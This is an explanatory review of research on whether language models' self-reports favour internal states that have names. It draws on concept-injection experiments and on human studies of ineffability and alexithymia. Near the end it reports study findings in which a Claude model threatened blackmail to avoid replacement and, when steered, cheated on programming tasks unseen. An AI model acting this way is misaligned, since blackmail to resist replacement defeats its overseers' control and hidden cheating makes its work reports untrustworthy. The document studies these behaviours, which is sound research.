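# Evaluating what language models report about internal states that have no ready word

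## The question and the background it needs

Large language models describe their own internal states in words they learned from human writing. Researchers use these descriptions, called self-reports, to study how models work, check them for safety and ask about their welfare. But human vocabulary developed to describe human lives, and a model may have internal states that nobody has ever needed to name. If models report states that have a ready word more often or more accurately than equally strong states that don't, their self-reports have a naming bias and give a skewed picture of what happens inside the models.

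*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic. Lindsey told the model Claude Opus 4.1 that a "thought" might have entered its processing from outside, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. The planted pattern of activity usually corresponded to a word such as "dust" or "poetry", but in one variant Lindsey planted random patterns with no known corresponding word. At four times the strength that worked best for the word patterns, the model detected something in 9 of 100 trials, against about 20% for the words. The words it gave for random patterns, and for word patterns with their sign reversed, included "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania" and followed no visible order. Lindsey suspects that the model made them up, although the detection itself may have been genuine.

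The result is hard to interpret. The model may have registered the pattern but had no word for it, or a random pattern may have so little effect inside a model that there was hardly anything to report. Telling possibilities like these apart takes some knowledge of what the patterns are and how researchers insert and read them.

### Activations, concept vectors and the tools for reading them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a vector, or long list of numbers, called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, describes the residual stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. After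 the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix W_U, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and it uses those scores to choose the next token. The numbers at any point in this process are the model's activations. A state here means a measurable pattern in the activations that affects what the model does, whether or not the model feels anything.

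To find the pattern for bread, Lindsey gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread." and records the activations at the token just before the answer. Lindsey then subtracts the average activations for the same prompt with many other words in place of "bread". This removes what the prompts have in common, such as being a request for information, and leaves the concept vector for bread. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) write the subtraction as v = a_concept − a_baseline.

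Concept injection then adds the vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer while the model reads an unrelated text:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the residual stream and α is the strength. Suppose the activations consisted of three numbers, with (4, 1, 3) for bread and an average of (1, 1, 2). The concept vector would be the difference, (3, 0, 1), and injecting it at strength 2 would add (6, 0, 2) to h. Real vectors have thousands of entries. At low strengths, the model usually reports nothing. At high strengths, it talks only about the concept or produces garbled text, which Lindsey calls "brain damage".

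With injection, the experimenter knows which vector was added and can check the model's report against it. The same arithmetic works for patterns without a name, since v can be a random vector or the difference between the model's activations on two texts whose contrast is hard to put into words. The check is imperfect even for a named concept such as bread. Lindsey warns that a concept vector may carry other meanings for the model besides the intended one.

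Researchers can use two tools to read activations without asking the model anything. The first is a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations with known labels, such as "pattern present" and "pattern absent". If the probe classifies new cases correctly, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it in its own computation. The labels don't have to be words in any language, so researchers can train a probe to detect "pattern 17" as well as "sadness".

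The logit lens does depend on words. It takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and multiplies it by W_U straight away, as if the remaining layers did not exist. Out comes a ranked list of tokens, in which an observer may see "yes" gaining ground halfway through a model that ends up answering "no". The method works well in late layers and poorly in early ones, where the model stores information in different coordinates. The Anthropic paper corrects for this with its Jacobian lens:

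lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

The matrix J is the average effect that a small change at that layer has on the final layer, computed over a thousand prompts. Setting J to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Both lenses output only tokens from the vocabulary, so an unnamed state may appear as scattered fragments or not at all. A researcher who relies on these lenses alone therefore biases the measurement toward states that have names.

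### What counts as an introspective report

Lindsey sets four criteria. The report must be accurate, which rules out a model that claims knowledge it lacks. It must also be grounded, meaning that the description would have changed if the state had been different. A model that calls itself a transformer because it learned the phrase in training is accurate but not grounded. The third criterion, internality, excludes a model that learns about its state by reading what it has already written. For example, a model might conclude from its own odd replies that a user had manipulated it.

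The last criterion, metacognitive representation, is the subtlest. If an experimenter stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love" and then asks what it is thinking about, the model may begin with "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" simply because that has become the likeliest word. Lindsey requires the model to have registered the state internally before or while reporting it. He therefore asks whether the model notices an unexpected thought, since a push towards "love" does not by itself produce a "yes". The experiments give only indirect evidence that models meet this criterion. An open question such as "What are you thinking about?" also favours states that have a name, because injecting the vector for "love" makes the correct answer more likely even without introspection, which cannot happen when the vector has no corresponding word.

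Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a less demanding "lightweight" definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do, and they attributed this account to imitation of human writers. They also asked an older Gemini model to estimate its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. At a low setting, the model judged from the consistency of its replies that the temperature was "relatively low". Comșa and Shanahan count this as introspection because the temperature affected the text from which the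 model inferred its answer.

It would fail Lindsey's test of internality, and others object to it on similar grounds. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, require a process more reliable than any an outsider could run with the same amount of computation or less. They found that models predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted that of other models. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, require this privileged access and also require the report to come from representations about the model's other representations. They point out that a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grow too large would detect injections reliably without using any such representations.

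Measuring naming bias requires only Lindsey's first three criteria. Internality is essential because a model with "ocean" injected may start writing about waves and then infer the answer from its own text, while an unnamed state provides no such clue. The condition that Singh and colleagues add is not needed at this stage, because a mechanism that reports "bread" but misses an unnamed pattern of the same strength produces biased reports, however shallow it is.

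### Degrees of lacking a word

Some states have no single word but can still be named with a phrase, though less easily. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, while English speakers use the phrase "light blue" for the lighter one. Similarly, the Jacobian lens shows "prompt injection", the trick of hiding instructions in a text that a model will read, as two separate tokens that a reader has to put together.

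Other states have no short description, and the term "unnamed" begins to apply to these. For example, a pattern might become active when a list is about to end, the writer sounds unsure and the topic has changed once already. A paragraph could explain this pattern, but no word or brief phrase would, so a model that had to answer in one word could hardly describe it correctly.

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Xeno-Interpretability* that a state could resist description altogether. They count any way of dividing a model's possible internal states into two groups as a property. If there are infinitely many states, there are uncountably many properties, but the finite strings of any alphabet are only countable, so some properties have no description. Real models store numbers with finite precision, which weakens the conclusion. With N possible states there are 2^N properties,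 and each can be described by listing the states that belong to it. However, strings of n letters from a 26-letter alphabet can distinguish at most 26^n properties, so most properties need a description of roughly N/4.7 letters. N is astronomically large even for a small network, so these descriptions exist in principle but are too long to be feasible.

Nearly all of those properties are arbitrary divisions that no model uses, so the argument does not show that trained models use any that people cannot describe. Pierucci and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether they do. Their distinction between designating a state and interpreting it is more useful to an evaluator. Researchers can locate a pattern, measure when it is active, change it and record the effects, using only a label such as "pattern 17", before anyone knows what it means. They can therefore test whether a model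 reports a state that neither they nor the model can describe.

### Four explanations of a missing report

*LLMs might have subjective experiences, but no concepts for them*, a post on the forum LessWrong, hypothesizes that models have states of their own but only human concepts for describing them. The post argues that training on human text teaches a model the concept of physical pain, although nothing in its training would have produced physical pain. The model has no such concept for whatever states its training did produce, and nothing rewards it for forming one or for telling anyone about them. The post discusses experiences, but the argument applies equally to functional states.

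A commenter replied that something other than concepts might also be missing. If Broca's area, a part of the human brain involved in producing speech, were attached to a tree, it would tell us little about the tree's inner states, because the circuits that model and describe a state add their own interpretation to the signals they receive. A system without machinery that reads the state has nothing to put into words. The post's author partly agreed, and suggested that such machinery would have to be causally entangled with the states it describes. This gives two possible explanations, a missing word and a missing connection between the state and the machinery that describes it. Experiments on injection suggest two more. In all four, saying that a model "notices" a state means only that its answer depends on whether the state is present.

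The first explanation is *no access*, meaning that the state influences behaviour but is not available to the processes that produce the model's answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* makes this plausible even for ordinary words. In the median case, only 6–7% of a concept vector's variance lies in the part of the activations that the Jacobian lens can read. When the researchers swapped one concept for another using only that part, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they used only the remaining 93% or so. An unnamed state might lie entirely in the part the lens cannot read. If so, the model should do no better than chance on any question about it, even yes or no. Neither a richer vocabulary nor weaker training against claims of inner states should help, though a probe could still find the state.

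A model may fail to report an internal state even when there is a word for it. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, injected a pattern associated with pain into several open models. The largest, Qwen2.5-32B, never named pain in 2,880 trials, although a probe could distinguish the pattern from sadness almost perfectly. A model's failure to report an unnamed state is therefore evidence of naming bias only if the same model reports a nameable state of equal strength.

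Under *nearest word*, the model has access to what is distinctive about the state but describes it with the closest term available. Lindsey's model did something like this when it described a pattern taken from text in capital letters as loudness or shouting. The model should then detect the state about as well as it detects nameable ones. Its wrong words should be similar for similar states, different for different ones, and stable when the question is repeated. Giving the model a suitable label should improve its answers. Ferrara saw part of this pattern in models trained to report certain states. They reported many new states as "nothing" and gave most of the others the label of a neighbouring state from their training.

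*Common guess* means that the model notices something unusual but has no access to what it is, so it guesses a word that comes easily. Lederman and Mahowald found that when Qwen3-235B named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" about three quarters of the time. On this account, the wrong words should be much the same whatever the state. The account explains correct names by the fact that injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to say "bread", whether or not it has recognised anything. An unnamed pattern doesn't make any particular word more likely. Naming bias would then appear in identification, the step of saying which state is present, but not in detection.

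Some evidence counts against that last prediction. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) compares injected concepts that the model Gemma3-27B often detected with those it often missed. Concepts that lay further along the direction separating the two groups also tended to be easier to verbalize, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. So nameability may affect whether a model detects a state at all. But every concept in the comparison already had a word, and a correlation does not show that being easier to verbalize makes a concept easier to detect.

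The remaining explanation is *suppression*: the answer forms inside the model, but habits from training block it. Developers often train models to deny having thoughts or feelings. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that removing the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) describe a Qwen model that denies an injection in its answers even though the logit lens shows signs of detection that fade in the final layers. Suppression predicts this combination, and also predicts that detection will recover when researchers change the prompt or weaken the refusals. It does not obviously predict a naming bias, since training against talk of feelings should suppress reports of "sadness" more than reports of a pattern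 nobody has named, which would push the bias the other way.

A model that has no access to an internal state and a model that suppresses its report of one both say that they detect nothing, so their transcripts look the same. To tell them apart, the evaluator needs a reading of the middle layers or a version of the model with weaker refusals. A single wrong word is just as ambiguous, because it could be the nearest word the model has for the state or just a common guess. To tell which, the evaluator needs many trials with several unnamed states, to see whether the wrong words change when the state does.

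## What people can report about experiences they cannot name

Psychologists have long dealt with people who fail to report an experience. Someone who cannot name a smell, for example, may not have noticed it, or may recognise it but lack the word. The two cases sound alike when people answer in their own words, but researchers can often tell them apart because a person who cannot name a smell may still match it to a sample, pick its name from a list or wrinkle their nose at it.

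### Perceiving more than one can name

People can tell apart about ten million colours, while English has eleven basic colour words. Mandik (2011) points out in *Color-consciousness conceptualism* that the gap is so large partly because the count of eleven leaves out phrases and rare words, such as "light blue" and "azure". Someone who doesn't know the word "vermilion" can still describe the shade as redder than orange and more orange than blood.

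Phrases help less with shades that a person cannot recognise on seeing them again. Bownds (2009), summarising a book by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, reports that people can distinguish more than 150 wavelengths of visible light when they only have to judge "same" or "different". The philosopher Diana Raffman argued in *On the Persistence of Phenomenology* (1995) that people can identify fewer than 15 wavelengths when they see each one alone. Her figures for pitch were about 1,400 distinguishable steps and about 80 recognisable categories.

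Raffman argued that people cannot name every shade they can distinguish because they remember colours less precisely than they see them. A viewer who sees two similar blues side by side can tell them apart. If the second blue appears a few seconds after the first has gone, the viewer can't say whether it is the same shade. To use a word for a shade, people must recognise the shade when they see it again, so they could not learn to apply words for the finest shades even if someone invented them. Metzinger and Walde, in *Commentary on Jakab's Ineffability of Qualia*, note that Raffman's "memory constraint" has four exceptions: pure red, yellow, green and blue.

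Mandik disputes this argument's premise that the two blues looked different when the viewer saw them one at a time. Surroundings affect how a colour looks, so each blue may simply have looked light blue on its own, with the difference appearing only when both were in view. Mandik concedes that the simplest form of this reply has trouble with an experiment that controls for the surroundings. The dispute bears on whether experience is richer than concepts, but an evaluator can use the finding whichever view is right, because comparing items side by side brings out differences that questions about one item at a time miss.

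Remembered colours also shift towards or away from the categories that words name. Bae, Olkkonen and colleagues describe a method in which participants see several coloured shapes and, after a short delay, reproduce the hue of one. According to Neuroscience News' *Why It's Hard To Remember Colors*, the team found that remembered hues shift towards the "best" examples of basic colours. *Representational shifts made visible* reports a shift away from the best example, so the direction seems to depend on the task.

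Smells are even harder to name. Most people can name only about half of everyday smells such as cinnamon and peanut butter, according to *Not All Flavor Expertise Is Equal*. Yet they can easily say whether a smell is pleasant. *Is That "Mr." or "Ms." Lemon?* notes that they are also much better at naming smells when they can choose from a list. Part of that gain comes from lucky guesses, which a researcher has to subtract. The rest comes from people who recognised the smell but could not come up with its name.

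### How much a word leaves out

Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, put a number on what gets lost between an experience and a report. They measure the richness of a state S by its entropy, the average number of yes-or-no answers, or bits, that it takes to specify which state occurred:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

What a report in words W fails to convey is the uncertainty that remains once the listener has heard it:

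H(S|W) = H(S) − I(S;W)

Here I(S;W) is the information the state and the word share. Ji and colleagues write M, for message, instead of W. On their definition, ineffability is a matter of degree, since the loss can be anywhere from zero to H(S).

Suppose a respondent can be in any of eight equally likely states, so specifying one takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. In the first vocabulary, four states have a word each and the respondent calls the other four "strange". A listener who hears a specific word knows the state exactly, but one who hears "strange" needs 2 more bits to identify it. In the second vocabulary, four words cover two states each.

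| | Four specific words plus "strange" | Four words for two states each |
|---|---|---|
| Loss for states 1–4 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Loss for states 5–8 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Average loss | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Both vocabularies lose 1 bit on average, so H(S|W) is the same, but only the first loses more information about some states than others. An evaluator looking for naming bias therefore has to calculate the loss for each state, or at least separately for states with and without names.

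The measure also doesn't depend on whether the words are right. Ji and colleagues imagine that Bob nearly always thinks of Beethoven when Alice thinks and talks about tennis. Bob's thoughts then predict Alice's very well, although they have nothing to do with tennis. A model that always called one unnamed state "mirror" and another "water" would likewise lose no information, even if neither word fitted. The nearest-word explanation predicts this combination of low loss and wrong words, whereas a model that gave the same common guess for every unnamed state would lose everything that distinguishes them.

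For communication between people, Ji and colleagues prefer a second measure, the length of the shortest computer program that could reconstruct the speaker's state from what the listener has. This measure does reflect the difference between tennis and Beethoven, but no general procedure can calculate it, so in practice an evaluator would measure H(S|W) and check the accuracy of the words separately.

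Some of the loss may occur before anyone looks for a word. Ji and colleagues model working memory as a system that settles into one of a limited number of stable patterns, called attractors. A drawing of a wire cube, for example, looks as if it faces one way or the other, and never halfway between. Many different paths of brain activity end in the same attractor, and speech has access only to the attractor A. It follows that

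H(S|W) ≥ H(S|A)

A better vocabulary can reduce the loss on the left side of the inequality, but not below the loss on the right. If the difference between two states disappears on the way to the attractor, no new word will recover it. The inequality follows from the model's assumptions. Ji and colleagues did not measure either side in people, so we can't use it to estimate how much of human ineffability arises before language.

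Rough evidence suggests that language carries far less information than the senses take in. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025) cites an estimate that the optic nerve carries about 10 million bits per second, and puts silent reading at about 190 bits per second, some 50,000 times less. The comparison exaggerates how much of their experience people fail to report, since much of the signal from the eye is redundant or never reaches awareness.

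In a 1960 experiment by George Sperling, people who saw a dozen letters for a fraction of a second could report only about four. When a tone sounded just after the display to indicate which row to report, they could give most of the letters in that row, whichever row it was. They must have had access to more letters than they could report before their impression of the display faded.

### What different languages make easy to say

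A missing word may reflect the language more than the experience. Levinson and Majid (2014), in *Differential Ineffability and the Senses*, distinguish *weak ineffability*, where one language cannot express something that another can, from *strong ineffability*, where no language can. Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, has no word for blue. A speaker can compare a blue thing to the shallow sea over sand, but the listener may wonder how shallow a sea the speaker means, or may think the comparison is about texture. Blue is only weakly ineffable, because English has a word for it.

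Languages seem to divide up colours in an economical way. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, analysed how speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies, and of American English, named 330 coloured chips. They asked how well each vocabulary minimised

I(M;W) − β I(W;Y)

The first term is the complexity of the vocabulary, or how much the speaker's word depends on which colour the speaker has in mind. The second is its accuracy, or how much a listener can learn about the colour from the word. β sets how much weight accuracy has relative to complexity. When β is 1 or less, a single word for all colours is optimal, and as β grows without limit, every chip has its own word. All the languages came close to the optimum for some value of β.

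The calculation depends on how often people need to talk about each colour, which Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated from the naming data. If vocabularies develop to serve people's need to talk about things, we shouldn't expect human language to have efficient words for states that occur only in a language model.

Languages can differ greatly in their words for smell. Majid, Burenhult and colleagues (2018), in *Olfactory language and abstraction across cultures*, tested 30 speakers of Jahai, the language of a group of hunter-gatherers in the Malay Peninsula, and 30 Dutch speakers matched for age and sex. Jahai has around a dozen words for qualities of smell, including one for bloody, fishy or meaty smells. The participants smelled 37 chemicals, each a single type of molecule with no obvious everyday source, and said what smell each one was.

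The Jahai speakers used one of these abstract smell words in 99.5% of their answers and took about 2 seconds to respond. The Dutch speakers took more than 13 seconds and gave 707 distinct answers, compared with 22 from the Jahai speakers. They most often named a source, such as flowers or manure. One described food that tastes good but stinks in the pot at granny's. The Jahai speakers also agreed with one another much more than the Dutch speakers did.

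Majid and colleagues also coded the facial muscle movements that began within two seconds of each smell. In both groups, the same chemicals tended to produce more of several movements associated with pleasure or disgust, such as lowering the brow. The correlations between the groups were moderate, at most about 0.5, and some movements showed no correlation. Still, the two groups' first reactions were more alike than their descriptions, so the Dutch speakers' trouble describing the smells was not a sign that they smelled nothing.

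The choice of smells may have widened the gap. Majid and colleagues selected the chemicals partly to match what they knew about Jahai smell words, because commercial tests mostly use pleasant fruity and flowery smells. Dutch speakers might have done better on a set built around Dutch words. There is also evidence from other languages, however. *Odor–color associations differ with verbal descriptors for odors* mentions similar vocabulary in Maniq, another hunter-gatherer language of Southeast Asia, and *Culture shapes how we describe facial expressions* cites a comparison of languages that found no universal ranking of the senses by how easy they are to describe.

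Faces may be a case of strong ineffability. Hardly anyone can describe a stranger well enough for someone else to pick them out at a station, and Levinson and Majid doubt that speakers of any language do much better. They offer two kinds of explanation. The brain's face-recognition system may pass on only its result, "that's Anna", leaving the details unavailable to the speaker. Alternatively, the details may be available, but language is poor at expressing exact proportions and relations among many parts. If the details are unavailable, even skilled artists should be as bad at drawing a face from memory as at describing it. Someone who can draw the face but not describe it must have access to the details.

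### Does putting an experience into words change it?

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler reported in *Verbal Overshadowing of Visual Memories* (1990) that describing a face can make it harder to recognise. Participants watched a video of a bank robbery, then either described the robber or did an unrelated task. Those who described him were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up. Describing a colour also impaired recognition, but describing a spoken statement did not. The impairment shrank when participants had to decide quickly, which suggests that the visual memory had survived and that the description interfered with its use.

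Later studies found smaller effects. Alogna and colleagues (2014) coordinated a replication across more than 20 laboratories, which confirmed the effect but showed that its size depends heavily on timing. Participants who described the robber straight after the video were 4 percentage points less likely to identify him than those who did not describe him. With a 20-minute delay before the description, the difference was 16 points.

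Describing an experience can make it harder to recognize later, and this effect may depend on how far a person's perception exceeds their vocabulary. In *The Misremembrance of Wines Past* (1996), Melcher and Schooler found that describing a wine impaired recognition in people who drank wine regularly but had no training in talking about it, but not in novices or trained experts. Asking people to name an experience can thus interfere with their later answers, especially when the experience is hard to name. Researchers can avoid this by asking for the comparison or choice first, or by using different participants for each question.

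People can also explain their behaviour fluently but get its cause wrong. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) gives many examples. In one, passers-by compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the best. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. In another, participants who had memorised the word pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They said they named it because it was the best-known brand or because their mother used it.

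Nisbett and Wilson argued that people work out such explanations from general beliefs about what causes what, and that an observer who had only heard about the situation would often give the same ones. Lindsey suspected this kind of confabulation when a model put words to random patterns. Nisbett and Wilson denied that people have direct access to the processes behind their judgments, but accepted that people know a good deal about their current sensations and feelings. Evidence that people invent causes therefore does not show that they also invent the states they report. For example, a shopper might correctly report that the last pair felt softest and be wrong only about why.

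The psychologist Russell Hurlburt studies inner experience with a method called Descriptive Experience Sampling. Participants carry a device that beeps at random moments, and they note what was in their experience just before each beep. Within a day, an interviewer helps them describe it and separate it from what they assume must have been there. For *The Phenomena of Inner Experience*, Heavey and Hurlburt (2008) collected ten such moments from each of 30 students. In about 22% of them, the students reported *unsymbolised thinking*, a definite thought without any words, images or other symbols. One participant in Hurlburt's research, for example, was wondering whether a friend would arrive in his car or his truck, without any words or pictures of either.

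If these reports are accurate, people can have specific thoughts without words and describe them afterwards. Hurlburt notes that some participants had thought this impossible before they started, which makes it less likely that they were just reporting what they already believed.

In *Describing Inner Experience?* (2007), Hurlburt and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel interview the same participant and argue about the answers. Schwitzgebel objects that memory may change the experience before the interview, and that the interviewer's questions, however careful, and beliefs from the surrounding culture may influence what the participant reports. Elsewhere, he observes that many Americans in the 1950s said they dreamed in black and white, while later generations say they dream in colour. He thinks it more likely that people described their dreams in terms of the films they knew than that dreams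 changed along with films.

Neither of them can settle the matter by examining the thought directly. Careful interviewing may reduce errors, but the interviewer has no independent record of what the person was experiencing before the beep. An experimenter who injects a vector into a model does have such a record.

### Alexithymia

Some people find it unusually hard to identify and describe their own feelings. The psychiatrist Peter Sifneos named this *alexithymia* in the early 1970s, from Greek words meaning roughly "no words for feelings". It is a trait that varies from person to person, not a diagnosis. Surveys commonly find high levels in about one in ten adults.

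Most studies measure it with the 20-item Toronto Alexithymia Scale, or TAS-20, which Bagby, Parker and Taylor published in 1994. Respondents rate their agreement with 20 statements from 1 to 5, so that totals run from 20 to 100. The statements fall into three groups:

- Seven concern difficulty identifying feelings, for example being confused about which emotion one has.
- Five concern difficulty describing feelings to others.
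- Eight concern externally oriented thinking, a habit of attending to outside events instead of inner life.

By convention, a score of 61 or more indicates alexithymia, a score of 51 or less indicates its absence, and scores from 52 to 60 are borderline.

One problem with the Toronto Alexithymia Scale (TAS-20) is that it relies on people who have trouble reporting their feelings to report that trouble accurately. Someone who has never identified feelings easily may not realise that other people do, and so may score too low. An anxious or unhappy person may score too high, and Leising, Grande and Faber argued in 2009 that the scale largely measures general psychological distress. The scale also records whether people agree that their feelings are confusing, not whether they fail when they try to name one.

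The Toronto Structured Interview for Alexithymia avoids some of these problems. A trained interviewer asks 24 questions, requests examples from the person's life and scores the answers. The interviewer can notice when someone who claims to understand their feelings can't describe one. But the answers still depend on how well the person talks.

The Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale (LEAS), which Lane and colleagues introduced in 1990, is a performance test. Respondents read 20 short scenes and write how they and another person would feel. In one scene, the respondent hits a finger with a hammer while a neighbour watches. An answer that mentions only pain scores low, "I'd feel bad" scores a little higher, and a specific emotion such as embarrassment scores higher again. Answers that give each person a distinct mixture of emotions score highest.

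If the TAS-20 and the LEAS measured the same ability, people with high scores on one should have low scores on the other. Maroti and colleagues combined the available studies in 2018 and found a correlation of only about −0.12. People's ratings of their own ability to describe feelings thus only weakly predict how well they do it on the LEAS. But the LEAS is not a neutral standard, because people with a large emotional vocabulary score higher on it.

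Physiological measures such as heart rate and skin conductance do not rely on words. They show arousal, but fear, anger and excitement can produce similar readings, so these measures are better at detecting a reaction than at identifying the emotion.

Researchers disagree about where the difficulty arises. The person may have the emotion but lack the language for it. Hobson and colleagues (2018), in *Language and Alexithymia*, studied 129 people with penetrating brain injuries. Those who were worse at naming ordinary objects also had more difficulty identifying their emotions, and damage to the inferior frontal gyrus, a language area, was associated with both problems. Because the naming task did not involve emotion, the result supports a role for language in general.

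A lack of words can't fully explain alexithymia, because some people with it also do poorly on tasks without words. In *Impaired Verbal and Nonverbal Emotion Recognition in Alexithymia*, Lane and colleagues (1996) asked people to match emotional expressions and situations, with words or with only pictures. People who scored high for alexithymia on the TAS-20 made more errors in both versions. However, the tasks concerned other people's emotions, so they are indirect evidence of how well these people recognise their own.

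A second view is that the problem lies in interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state. On this view, a person who cannot tell a racing heart from a tense stomach will have trouble identifying fear. Herbert, Herbert and Pollatos (2011) found that people with higher alexithymia scores were less accurate at counting their own heartbeats. Hogeveen and colleagues (2016) linked acquired alexithymia to damage in the anterior insula, a brain region involved in sensing the body. But Zamariola and colleagues (2018) found no relation between heartbeat counting and alexithymia. The counting task is also a doubtful measure of interoception, because people can score well by estimating how much time has passed and knowing roughly how fast a heart beats.

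The emotional response itself may also differ, though the physiological results conflict. Stone and Nielson (2001) found normal bodily responses in people with alexithymia who had trouble recognising the emotion, which suggests that they had the reaction but did not report it. Neumann and colleagues (2004) asked young women to recall an event that had made them angry. Those with higher alexithymia scores responded less strongly but took longer to recover, which is hard to explain by vocabulary alone.

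Lane and colleagues proposed in 2015 to separate two conditions that had both been called alexithymia. In *anomia*, the person has a distinct feeling but cannot name it. In *affective agnosia*, the person shows the bodily signs of an emotion but has not formed a distinct feeling. Both are plausible, and the brain-injury studies suggest that more than one kind of damage can lead to the same questionnaire score. A clinician therefore cannot tell from the score alone whether to teach a patient emotion words or to help them notice what is going on in their body.

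### Telling a missing word from a missing difference

When someone cannot name a state, it takes a second kind of response, such as matching, to show whether they can still tell it apart from others. A respondent who cannot name two smells but reliably picks the one that matches a sample has perceived the difference and lacks the words. If matching also fails, the difference may have been lost before naming, or the matching task may have demanded too much memory.

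The second response must not depend on the missing word, even indirectly. *Semantic impairment disrupts perception, memory, and naming of secondary but not primary colours* describes this problem in patients who were losing their knowledge of meanings and struggled to sort colours. Healthy people might have sorted the colours well by silently naming each one, which the patients could not do. The researchers therefore had participants match colours to a sample, which does not require names. The patients also had trouble perceiving and remembering secondary colours, so their difficulty went beyond finding words.

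For a language model, the second response might be a forced choice, scored with a measure such as d′ that separates sensitivity from a readiness to say yes. It could instead be a set of similarity judgments that a researcher uses to map the model's states. But people can also convey an experience without language, through facial expression, heart rate or drawing, whereas a text-only model gives every answer in tokens, even if the answer is "A", "7" or "the same". Changing the format removes the need for a particular word, but the answer still depends on the processes the model uses to produce text. The closest equivalent to a bodily measure is a probe of the model's internal activations.

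Raffman's explanation is that people can't remember fine shades because their memory is coarser than their perception. This doesn't carry over directly to language models either. A model that uses attention can retrieve information stored from earlier tokens in the same conversation, so if it fails to recognise a pattern the second time, the cause may be quite different.

The states also differ. A person who smells an unfamiliar chemical uses a nose that evolved to detect chemicals. When a researcher injects a random vector into a model, the model may be in a state that nothing in its training prepared it to process. If it then reports nothing, it would be more like a person who can't see ultraviolet light than one who can't name a smell.

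Questionnaires transfer worst to language models, because a model has probably read about the TAS-20 and about people with alexithymia, and can answer all 20 items consistently whatever its internal state. However, researchers can restart a model from exactly the same point and ask for a name in one run and a comparison in another, which they can't do with a human witness who has already described the robber.

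## Choosing the states to test and measuring how nameable they are

Most experiments on self-report begin with a list of words. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used 500 words, from "garlic" to "irony", and found a vector for each by giving the word to the model. Gemma detected the injected vectors 38% of the time on average, but that figure covers only states that have a name. Adding more words can't reveal a naming bias, because every added state would also have a name.

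An evaluator also needs states that no word names and a measure of how nameable each state is. The nameable and unnamed states must be alike in other respects that affect reports, or the comparison will be misleading.

### An emotion study built on 171 words

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for patterns in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions. They started from 171 English words and phrases, such as "happy", "desperate" and "worn out". For each one, Claude wrote 1,200 short stories, 12 on each of 100 topics, about a character who felt that way. The researchers ran the stories through the model, averaged the activations for each emotion from the 50th token onwards and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral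 dialogues, which left one vector for each emotion.

The vectors respond to situations as well as to emotional language. When a user reports taking Tylenol and feeling great, raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams increases activity along the "terrified" vector in the later layers. The arrangement of the vectors also resembles human judgments. The direction along which they differ most correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are.

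Adding the vectors to the activations changes what the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between pairs of activities and turned its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. In another test, an earlier version of the model threatened to reveal an executive's affair in 22% of runs to prevent its own replacement. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the activations' usual size raised the rate to 72%, and adding "calm" instead lowered it to zero.

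The "desperate" vector also made Claude more likely to cheat on programming tasks that had no honest solution. In one such transcript, Claude cheated without any visible sign of desperation, so a state can affect behaviour without leaving any trace in the text that a reader or the model itself could notice.

These are strong results about states that have names, but the method cannot find unnamed ones. Each vector depends on stories written about a named emotion, and nobody can ask for stories about a state that has no description. Subtracting the average also removes anything that all 171 emotions have in common.

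When something happens inside the model that isn't quite an emotion, Sofroniew and colleagues see only which of their 171 vectors respond. The "desperate" vector activated when Claude noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. The "surprised" vector activated when a user mentioned an attached contract that was missing, and the researchers suggest that this vector may respond broadly to broken assumptions. The nearest available word can therefore shape how researchers describe a state before anyone asks the model about it.

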